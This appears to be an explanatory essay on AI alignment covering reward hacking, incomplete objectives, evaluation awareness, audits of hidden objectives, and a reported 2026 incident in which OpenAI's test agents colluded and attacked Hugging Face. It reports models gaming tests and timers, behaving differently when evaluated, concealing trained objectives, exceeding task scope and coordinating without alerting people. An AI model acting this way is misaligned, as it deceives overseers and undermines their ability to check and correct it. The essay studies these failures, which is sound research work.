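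A stronger search makes an incomplete goal more dangerous because it reaches more cases that nobody considered when stating the goal. Suppose Ana asks her assistant for the flat with the lowest rent per square metre. Suppose also that one listing in a thousand is a fraud, and that the frauds always look cheapest. If the assistant checks five listings, her instruction is good enough, because the chance of picking a fraud is about 0.5 per cent. If it checks 5,000, the chance rises to about 99.3 per cent.

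### A model of what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective is sure to do harm. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and her utility $U$ rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a proxy for her utility, a measurable objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world in small steps to maximise the proxy.

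Two attributes are enough to show what happens. Ana has ten free hours a week, which she divides between exercise ($a$) and her friends ($b$), so $a + b = 10$. Her utility is

$$U = \ln a + \ln b,$$

which means that each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the one before. She has been neglecting her exercise, so she lets an assistant run her diary and tells it to increase $a$.

| Exercise ($a$) | Friends ($b$) | Ana's utility ($U$) |
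|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the assistant makes her better off. At five hours of each, another minute of exercise is worth as much to her as the minute with friends that it replaces. Each further shift towards exercise makes her worse off, and at eight hours of exercise she is only as well off as she was at the start. At 9.9 hours, exercise is worth about 0.1 per extra hour and time with friends about 10, but the assistant still moves her remaining time with friends into exercise. The proxy rises all the way down the table, so someone who checked only the proxy would think that everything was going well.

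Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level of an attribute may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which utility is certain to fall below any given level. The first is that, for every level $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ form a compact set. Loosely, moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, the result applies whichever attributes the proxy mentions and however the robot searches.

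The compactness condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It holds if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each further unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the benefit of a further unit, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the person gets more of that attribute. Ana's ten hours fit this description. The logarithms restrict the example to positive hours, but the reasoning is the same.

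The result does not always hold. Suppose Ana has a standing two-hour dinner with friends that the assistant can't cancel. Then the most extreme split it can reach is eight hours of exercise and two with friends, which gives her a utility of 2.77. If she had started with one hour of exercise and nine with friends, a utility of 2.20, she would end up better off even though the assistant had pushed its incomplete goal as far as it could. If her utility were $a + b$, so that an hour of one always made up for an hour of the other, she would lose nothing. The model also assumes that the attributes always compete. If Ana's friends took up running, the assistant might increase both.

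The harm also depends on the assistant continuing with one fixed goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a person who can replace the proxy at regular intervals. They show that if she always names the attributes that matter most to her at that moment, and the robot doesn't waste resources, then small enough improvements in the proxy also make her better off. Ana would name exercise at 2 and 8, and stop the assistant at 5 and 5. She needs to know only what she is shortest of, not her whole utility function. But she has to notice in time, which is Wiener's condition again. Without the assumption about waste, a robot could destroy a great deal of $b$ for a tiny gain in $a$, and the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

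People often leave out what is hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, whose squares can add up to at most 100. With 5 of each, utility is 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement quality gets about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, so utility is about 14.1. When the system started with plenty of diversity and well-being, utility eventually fell below its initial level for every pair of attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried as the proxy objective.

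### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975. A measure that tracks something people want tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimise the measure. Some universities, for instance, have turned away their most qualified applicants so they would look more selective. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system optimises an imperfect proxy and does poorly on the true reward.

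Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are immune. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect by the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total by the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an optimiser can raise it by any amount without lowering the true reward.

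Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone (worth 1) to cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. The owner can safely leave out details as long as everything left out, taken together, matters no more than any single thing the proxy includes.

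This breaks down if the robot may act at random. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 by the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and tossing a coin over the attic scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or ranks all policies as equally good. This is roughly because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two sums have weights in different proportions, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible by the proxy doesn't help, because that set still leaves room for such changes.

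However, for any finite set of policies that behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reduces the set to two: its corrected proxy is unhackable relative to the policy that scores best on that corrected proxy and a reference policy that people already accept. In effect, optimising the corrected proxy cannot leave people worse off than the reference policy would have.

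The theorem over all policies shows less than it may seem to, because its definition of hackability counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, however slight, and whether the proxy overrates a bad policy or underrates a good one. A dishwashing robot's proxy would give a low score to a policy that solved climate change and left the plates dirty, but nobody needs to worry that the robot will stumble on that policy. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, and favours one that applies only to proxies that were already reasonable and sets a threshold for how badly the true reward has to suffer.

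In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards for nine simulated settings, and Skalse and colleagues report that optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes another finding by Pan and colleagues, that more capable agents often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. Großmann cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which optimising harder against a learned reward first improved performance by a more trusted standard and then reduced it, a pattern Ana's diary also follows.

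### How contracts work without being complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that AI researchers should study how people have delegated to one another for thousands of years without a complete statement of goals. The ideal in economics is a complete contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes one, because people can't think of everything that might happen, drafting takes time and money, and a court can't enforce a term it has no way to check. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

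Each of these difficulties has a counterpart in designing a reward, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that wrong rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even when engineers are careful. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to score in advance.

Economists have learned to allow for gaps when they design contracts. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test results, the teachers have a reason to spend less time on things the test doesn't measure, such as creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though test results are easy to measure. Similarly, a designer who can't reliably reward considerate driving may need to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed. Another remedy is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears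 all the consequences of running it. The equivalent for a machine would be to give it the true human utility function, which nobody has.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most weight on the law and custom that complete a contract for both sides. In an example they take from Dario Amodei and colleagues, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Breaking the vase doesn't lower its reward, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round it. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court settling the matter would find an implied term about not breaking things.

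These terms depend on the circumstances, so designers can't simply copy them into the machine. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, it is probably right to break the vase, unless those people consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can work out what a community would condemn in a given case and count that condemnation against an action.

The comparison is helpful, but the threat of penalties works on a worker because she brings her own interests, and that is missing in the case of AI. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an AI system's interests can conflict with its principal's simply because nobody could specify its objective completely. The gap in the contract can then cause the conflict, and a court would have to settle it using rules the machine may give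 no weight to. Courts also act after the event, so they suit harms that somebody can repair or compensate for.

### Goals that people can't express, haven't formed or will change

An incomplete statement can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Sometimes Ana knows what she wants but can't put it into words, like someone who recognises the right flat when she walks in. Examples, comparisons and follow-up questions can help, because the assistant has something definite to find out.

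In other cases Ana hasn't formed the goal yet. She may have no view on whether she would give up a garden for a shorter commute until she has seen some flats. As with the safe bet and the long shot, the way the assistant asks may then determine her answer. People who write contracts sensibly leave some terms open on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more, or let a third party decide. For an AI system, that would mean deferring some choices instead of guessing, although somebody would still have to bear the consequences of waiting.

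People's goals can also change after the system has started work, and the system itself may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this with a family of reward functions, $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, instead of a single one, where $\theta$ stands for what the person currently cares about. The system's actions can alter $\theta$, so the same step can get a different score before and after the change.

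Suppose the assistant can find only city flats. Today Ana would give a city flat 4 out of 10. If the assistant spent the summer showing her roof terraces, by autumn she would give the same flat 9 and be glad she had changed her mind. An assistant that aims for a high score in the autumn will therefore show her the terraces. By her present standards, it will have spent three months changing her tastes and achieved nothing else. Scoring everything by her present standards would remove this incentive, but the assistant would then have no reason to help her discover tastes she doesn't have yet. In the bicycle advertisement example, the difficulty was inferring whether Ana's goals had changed. Here the assistant knows every version of her goals but still has to be told which one to serve. The same work shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence of this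 kind.

Großmann argues that the problem is worse for humanity as a whole, because human values don't define a single, unchanging target. People disagree about what the target should be, which is a normative question. They also don't know exactly what people want or what an action will lead to. For example, a drug company might ask an AI system to optimise a harmless protein interaction that a new pathogen later turns out to use. The target also changes over time, and AI can change it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". If years of talking to AI systems made people more willing to let those systems act independently, the systems would have helped to change the standard by which people judge them.

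Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling reply, in an argument Großmann discusses, that people can accept that their values differ and still align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than looking for the one correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, but the move may be worthwhile, because people who disagree deeply about a law often agree that the election behind it was fair, and they can rerun the process when their values change. People can therefore use a fair process to decide whose view should count without finding one correct set of values, though the principles they write down will still have gaps, much as a contract does.

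His argument is also weaker for smaller tasks. The assistant looking for a flat doesn't need to settle what humanity values. Großmann concedes that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

### Don't language models already understand what people mean?

A modern language model would probably infer that the robot should walk round the vase. It has learned from a great deal of text about breakages, apologies and employers, so nobody has to list these things for it. Many older examples of reward hacking involved systems without such knowledge. OpenAI rewarded one system, which had no concept of a race, for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the boat went round in circles hitting targets without ever finishing. If the trouble came only from machines taking instructions too literally, progress in language models would have solved much of it.

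But an agent can understand an intention without trying to carry it out. A confidence trickster, for example, has to understand what his victim wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that a machine would need both to predict which actions a community judges wrongful and to give those actions negative weight. Learning from text provides much of the first ability, but the second depends largely on later training, which again uses proxies.

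One common proxy is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked" to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. On average, the reward models scored the good answer higher in between 67.5 and 84.1 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. On one type of attack, which strips out expressions of uncertainty, one of them scored the good answer higher only 21 per cent of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most types of attack than several much smaller ones, so size alone didn't solve the problem. A language model trained against such a reward model could correctly predict which answer people would prefer and still learn to give the hacked one.

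At least one case comes from outside the laboratory. Großmann reports that during the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, one agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that they should continue. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of a motive, but this agent evidently had the relevant information and went ahead anyway.

### How often do AI systems exploit a faulty objective?

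Recent tests give a mixed answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks to carry out with software tools and recorded how often they exploited a loophole. These are some of its results:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 76.1% | 0.8% |

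DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9 per cent, and sometimes tried to change a task's constraints to succeed. The rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that hadn't had the same reinforcement learning (training by reward). This suggests that optimising harder for a reward can teach a model to look for loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, treats the comparison as suggestive only, because it comes from one family of models and one set of tasks. The survey also describes cases that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in leading models. In some cases the models exploited visible tests or stored answers, and in others they interfered with the timer that measured their performance.

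The table counts against the idea that more capable models always exploit more, since the two models that completed the most tasks had no recorded exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides similar evidence. It planted four types of loophole in 21 text-based games, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out for their few exploits and many honest wins. Developers can apparently train a model to be both capable and less inclined to cheat, at least where they know what cheating looks like. These findings make it hard to treat Pan's result as a general law, and *EvalSafetyGap* draws no conclusion from the rates about the overall effect of scale.

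A low rate may still matter if people use a system enough. At 0.6 per cent, a million tasks would produce 6,000 exploits, though most might be trivial. Researchers can't simply average rates from different tests, because the rates depend on whether the model could see the scoring code, how many times it tried, and what counted as an exploit. In the text-based games, a model's tendency to exploit one kind of loophole didn't predict what it would do with another. Rates also varied widely within a single kind, partly because some bugs were easier to find.

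## What can testing and inspection show about an AI system's goals?

Developers can test an AI system in thousands of situations, but the person delegating to it usually wants to know how it will behave in others. An observer can try to infer the system's goals and beliefs from its behaviour in tests, then use them to predict what it will do in new situations. This works only if the test behaviour reveals enough about those goals and beliefs.

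### Two predictions from one record

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how well an observer can predict an agent from its behaviour when almost everything favours the observer. Their observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and has seen the results of every action in the environment where the agent trained. The agent always picks the action it expects to turn out best, and it knows how likely each result is after each action in the training environment. The observer lacks only the agent's world model, its picture of what causes what. Bellot and colleagues write this model as a set of equations, but they don't claim that the agent contains anything that looks like those equations.

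In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to do well. Blood pressure, which takes the value 0 or 1, also affects the disease. The patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. In the training environment, the treatments work like this:

| Patient type | Blood pressure | Does treatment 0 work? | Does treatment 1 work? |
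|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 helps three types out of five and treatment 0 helps two, so the AI prescribes treatment 1. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 already. But the training data contain no examples of the other three types with a blood pressure of 1, so the AI could believe various things about them. Here are two world models that both fit the training data exactly:

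| Patient type, with the second drug | Model A: treatment 0 | Model A: treatment 1 | Model B: treatment 0 | Model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of patients who do well | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with model A will keep prescribing treatment 1, because it expects 80 per cent of patients to do well on it and only 20 per cent on treatment 0. An AI with model B will switch to treatment 0, because it expects 80 per cent to do well on it and 40 per cent on treatment 1. The two AIs have the same goal and have behaved identically so far. More data from the training environment won't distinguish the models, because both give the same probabilities there.

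An observer who saw Ana apply for two jobs couldn't tell whether she was optimistic about London or just wanted it more. In this case, the observer knows the goal from the start but still can't predict the choice.

### When can an observer rule an action out?

An observer can sometimes rule out an action the agent might take, which may be enough for safety if that action is the dangerous one. In the medical example, 40 per cent of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 worked for all of them. The AI must therefore expect treatment 1 to help at least 40 per cent of patients, even if it fails for everyone else. Treatment 0 worked for half of those patients, or 20 per cent of the total. If it also works for the remaining 60 per cent, it will help 80 per cent, so the AI might expect it to help as many as that. Because 80 per cent is more than 40 per cent, the observer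 can't rule out the AI choosing treatment 0.

The same comparison works in general. Suppose the new environment fixes some variable $Z$ at the value $z$, and $Y = 1$ means a good result. If the agent has no further information about the individual case, the observer can rule out an action $d^*$ when some other action $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Y=1, Z=z) \; > \; P_{d^*}(Y=1, Z=z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(Z=z).$$

The left side is the worst that $d$ could do in the new environment, and the right side is the best that $d^*$ could do. All of these probabilities come from the training environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact, so if no alternative action satisfies it, some world model fits all the data and makes $d^*$ the best choice.

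The last two terms add up to the share of training cases in which the new condition did not hold. The agent is therefore easier to predict when the condition was more common in training. If blood pressure had been 1 in more than two-thirds of the training patients, and the treatments had worked equally well for them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

An observer can also predict more about an AI that has trained in several environments. Suppose the hospital's plan changes both blood pressure and diet, and only 40 per cent of the training patients had the new values of both. The AI has also trained on a trial that fixed only diet, in which 80 per cent of patients had the blood pressure the plan would set. If treatment 1 worked for all of that 80 per cent and treatment 0 worked for half of them, then under the new plan treatment 1 would help at least 80 per cent of patients and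 treatment 0 at most 60 per cent. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. This works only if the AI's own beliefs about the trial are accurate, because the observer can't infer what the AI believes from results that only the observer has seen.

If the AI learns that something will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any action. The hospital might warn it that blood pressure will follow a different pattern among the new patients, without describing the pattern. The AI then has to guess, and either treatment could look better depending on its guess. Bellot and colleagues show that no amount of training data narrows the possibilities in this case. Partial information about the change can help, but may not be enough to rule out either treatment. In one version of the example, the AI learns that 90 per cent of its new patients have a blood pressure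 of 1, compared with 40 per cent in training. Under the limits that Bellot and colleagues derive, the AI could still choose either treatment, although the researchers point out that tighter limits may exist.

### When the observer doesn't know the goal either

With AI systems the goal is usually in question too, since a system may not pursue what its developers rewarded. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that cares about its own idea of health instead of the biological marker that its developers recorded. The effect shows up in the lowest possible value of the advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 over treatment 0:

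| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| Known goal, accurate beliefs about training | −0.40 |
| Known goal, slightly inaccurate beliefs | −0.55 |
| The AI's idea of health agrees at least 90% of the time when the marker is good | −0.64 |
| No assumed link between the AI's goal and the marker | −1.00 |

A value of −1 is the lowest possible, so in the last case the observer can learn nothing from the AI's training behaviour about what it will do with the new patients. To predict that, the observer has to assume something about how the system's goal relates to what its developers measured. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to test whether the goal is the right one.

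Knowing more about how the agent thinks the world works can narrow the range again. For example, an observer might know that the AI doesn't expect any hidden factor to affect both blood pressure and recovery once it has allowed for a patient's age. This knowledge has to come from something other than the AI's behaviour, such as the system's design.

An agent's behaviour can also fail to show how the agent views its own actions. Suppose an AI decides who gets a loan. On one definition, it intends to be fair to men and women if, according to its own world model, each applicant would have done equally well had they been of the other sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that any pattern of decisions is compatible with this intention. Someone who has seen only the decisions can therefore never show that the AI is unfair according to its own world model, or that it is even close to fair.

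### What does a passed test prove?

Unlike the medical AI, a language model may behave differently during a test, because it may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what passing a test can prove about a model with this ability.

His main theorem assumes that the tester sees the system in only a limited set of situations, that some of the systems that might be under test can respond to signs of a test, and that at least two of the possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. No test limited to those situations can then tell these two apart. Good behaviour shows that the system is one of those that behave well under the test conditions, but not which one.

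Santos-Grueiro gives the example of robots that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The tests use 1,000 layouts, all with guardrails beside the bridge, but only half the layouts in real use have them. One robot avoids lava everywhere. Another depends on the guardrails to find its way, and falls in without them. A third has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, so it crosses safely when it sees a lot of guardrails and otherwise risks a short cut near the lava. All three robots pass every test. If a robot fell into lava in real use, that would rule out the first kind, but it might not show whether the robot had lost its way or had a different goal. The remedies differ, since more practice without guardrails could fix the second robot but might only teach the third to recognise tests better.

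The theorem's third assumption nearly contains its conclusion, so the proof is short. The theorem shows that a bad system could pass, but not how likely training is to produce one. Santos-Grueiro calls it a conditional result and accepts that tests are good at finding particular failures. He also trained a small language model that followed a rule when the prompt made it obvious that it was being evaluated, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied this. Ordinary training methods can therefore produce such a system on purpose, but this experiment doesn't show how often they do so by accident.

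Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem than the limited number of tests. If the tests were a random sample of real use and the system couldn't recognise them, 3,000 tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand cases. Factories check light bulbs this way. The inference fails when the system can recognise tests, because its behaviour in them is no longer a sample of its behaviour in use.

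How far the two can differ depends on how much the system can tell. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 60 per cent of tests and 40 per cent of real conversations, and nothing else separates them. Even a model that made the most of this clue could change the rate of any action by only 20 percentage points between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a general limit of this kind,

$$\text{largest difference in the rate of any action} \; \le \; \sqrt{2I},$$

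where $I$ measures how much the model's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If they reveal nothing, the model has to behave the same way in both. But the observations include everything the model sees. Removing a telltale phrase won't be enough if, for instance, only real users ever give the model access to a bank account.

Models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so this rise doesn't by itself show that test results are misleading. A 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, which Großmann cites, provides more direct evidence. After extra training on texts that described how evaluations work, models refused harmful requests more often in safety tests, which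 suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Researchers can find out how much testers miss by giving them a model with a hidden objective that the researchers already know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward, then trained it to conceal this objective. They gave the model to four teams that didn't know the objective, and three found it. This shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

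*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor instead of human teams and 56 models instead of one. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The researchers taught the behaviours through either example conversations or documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any was right.

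| What the auditor had, besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words another model had supplied | 51.6% |
| Records of test conversations from an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after a push towards honesty in its activations | 22.3% |

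The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to keep the secret. They worked only when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor. Without that help, the auditor did no better with these methods than with conversation alone, and it never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it.

More evidence sometimes made the auditor worse. With records of test conversations, it found models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64 investigations, down from 60 without them, though it found models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64, up from 17. Many of the recorded conversations were about sabotage and similar dangers, and the auditor followed up ideas from them, such as self-preservation, instead of exploring for itself.

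Success also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with models that had learned their secrets from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time with models that had learned their secrets from conversations and had the stronger training. With those models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of these models is most like a future system with something to hide.

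These rates are hard to apply to a real audit. Haiku 4.5 is not a leading model, and a better auditor might do better with the same evidence. But Haiku's task was also easier than a real audit, because it was told that each model had a planted behaviour and was allowed ten guesses. Since every model in the main comparison had a planted behaviour, the results don't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that had none. A real auditor has to decide whether there is a hidden objective at all, and a false positive could lead a developer to train away something harmless and miss the actual problem.

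### What does looking inside add?

An auditor with access to a model's activations can look for traces of an objective that the model doesn't mention. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several methods. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into simpler patterns, called features, many of which people can label with a topic. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to describe activations in words. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the model's computation into the words they make most likely at that point. In steering, the auditor adds a pattern to the activations and compares the resulting answers with the normal ones.

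These tools clearly helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. For the version trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with conversation alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder helped because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy. But two of the tools that didn't use the model's internals did slightly better, with 15.

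On average across models of that type, the internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but they lowered it by three or four percentage points for models given the stronger training against confession. None of the tools helped the auditor notice the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. The auditor usually found that behaviour by having the model write messages as if it were a user. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how it treated people from different companies.

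The auditor still had to interpret what it found. For models that cheat on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming problems. These features are closely related to the cheating, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. A feature about programming problems has many possible explanations, most of them innocent. As Chalmers argued, finding a concept in a system doesn't show what attitude the system takes towards it. In the regulation case, the features led the auditor to the topic, but it had to talk with the model further to discover that the model opposed regulation.

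Intervening on a model can also create false evidence. When pushed towards honesty, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. An auditor who believed the confessions would have been worse off than one who had never looked inside the models.

Developers can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In work by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI auditor compared a model's activations before and after some extra training and identified the subject of that training much more accurately than auditors who could only ask questions. This method combines two of the four kinds of evidence, internal workings and history of formation. But extra training on one narrow subject changes only a small part of a model and leaves readable traces, while a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training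 might leave none.

Internal evidence could in principle get around the limit set by Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which applies only to behaviour. If two robots behave identically in every test but only one computes the density of guardrails before choosing a route, an inspector could tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro accepts this but notes that researchers still can't reliably show that an internal feature reflects a lasting commitment rather than a rule of thumb that holds only in tests. The studies of AuditBench's models support using internal evidence to decide what to test, then using the test results to check what that evidence means.

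### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of exercises. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that most of them seem to have wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to the exercises, as one might guess.

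Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Few observers have had so much evidence about what a group of agents was thinking.

Many of the exercises were impossible by accident, and agents given impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the exercises. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers and would fail them for cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could simply have handed in their answers.

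They were therefore in much the same position as the Ana who wrongly believes that the short road is closed. They already had the right answers but spent days on an elaborate attack, so an observer who assumed that they understood the scoring might conclude that they wanted something other than a passing score. Their written reasoning and messages revealed the false belief, which would have been very hard to infer from the attack alone.

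To study motives in more detail, METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
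| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR says these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want to see earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had judged them. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help, and hoped to find something interesting and share it.

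METR stands by its main conclusions but acknowledges weaknesses in the evidence. Its researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes, tended to accept an agent's own view of its actions, and might have been deceptive without METR noticing. About 7 per cent of the records contained actions that the agents had disguised. All the examples METR found were small and obvious trials, but it can't rule out better-disguised actions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it says that wanting companies to invite investigators in future influenced some of its wording.

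METR has firmer support for the claim that the agents knew the attack was not part of their task. In a sample of the records, they often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and METR found no case where an agent decided that the attack was allowed. OpenAI's original instructions had also told them to use only one specified method. Großmann argues that a fair judgement needs a standard set beforehand, as these instructions were, because people can describe almost any bad outcome as unintended afterwards. Across all the records, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so.

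It is less clear what disposition led the agents to act this way. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances and could help only the others, and METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. This suggests that they weren't cooperating only to get a passing score for themselves. They may have been disposed to help other agents. Or they may have learned to treat messages from other agents as instructions, since one researcher told METR that their training had included some collaboration.

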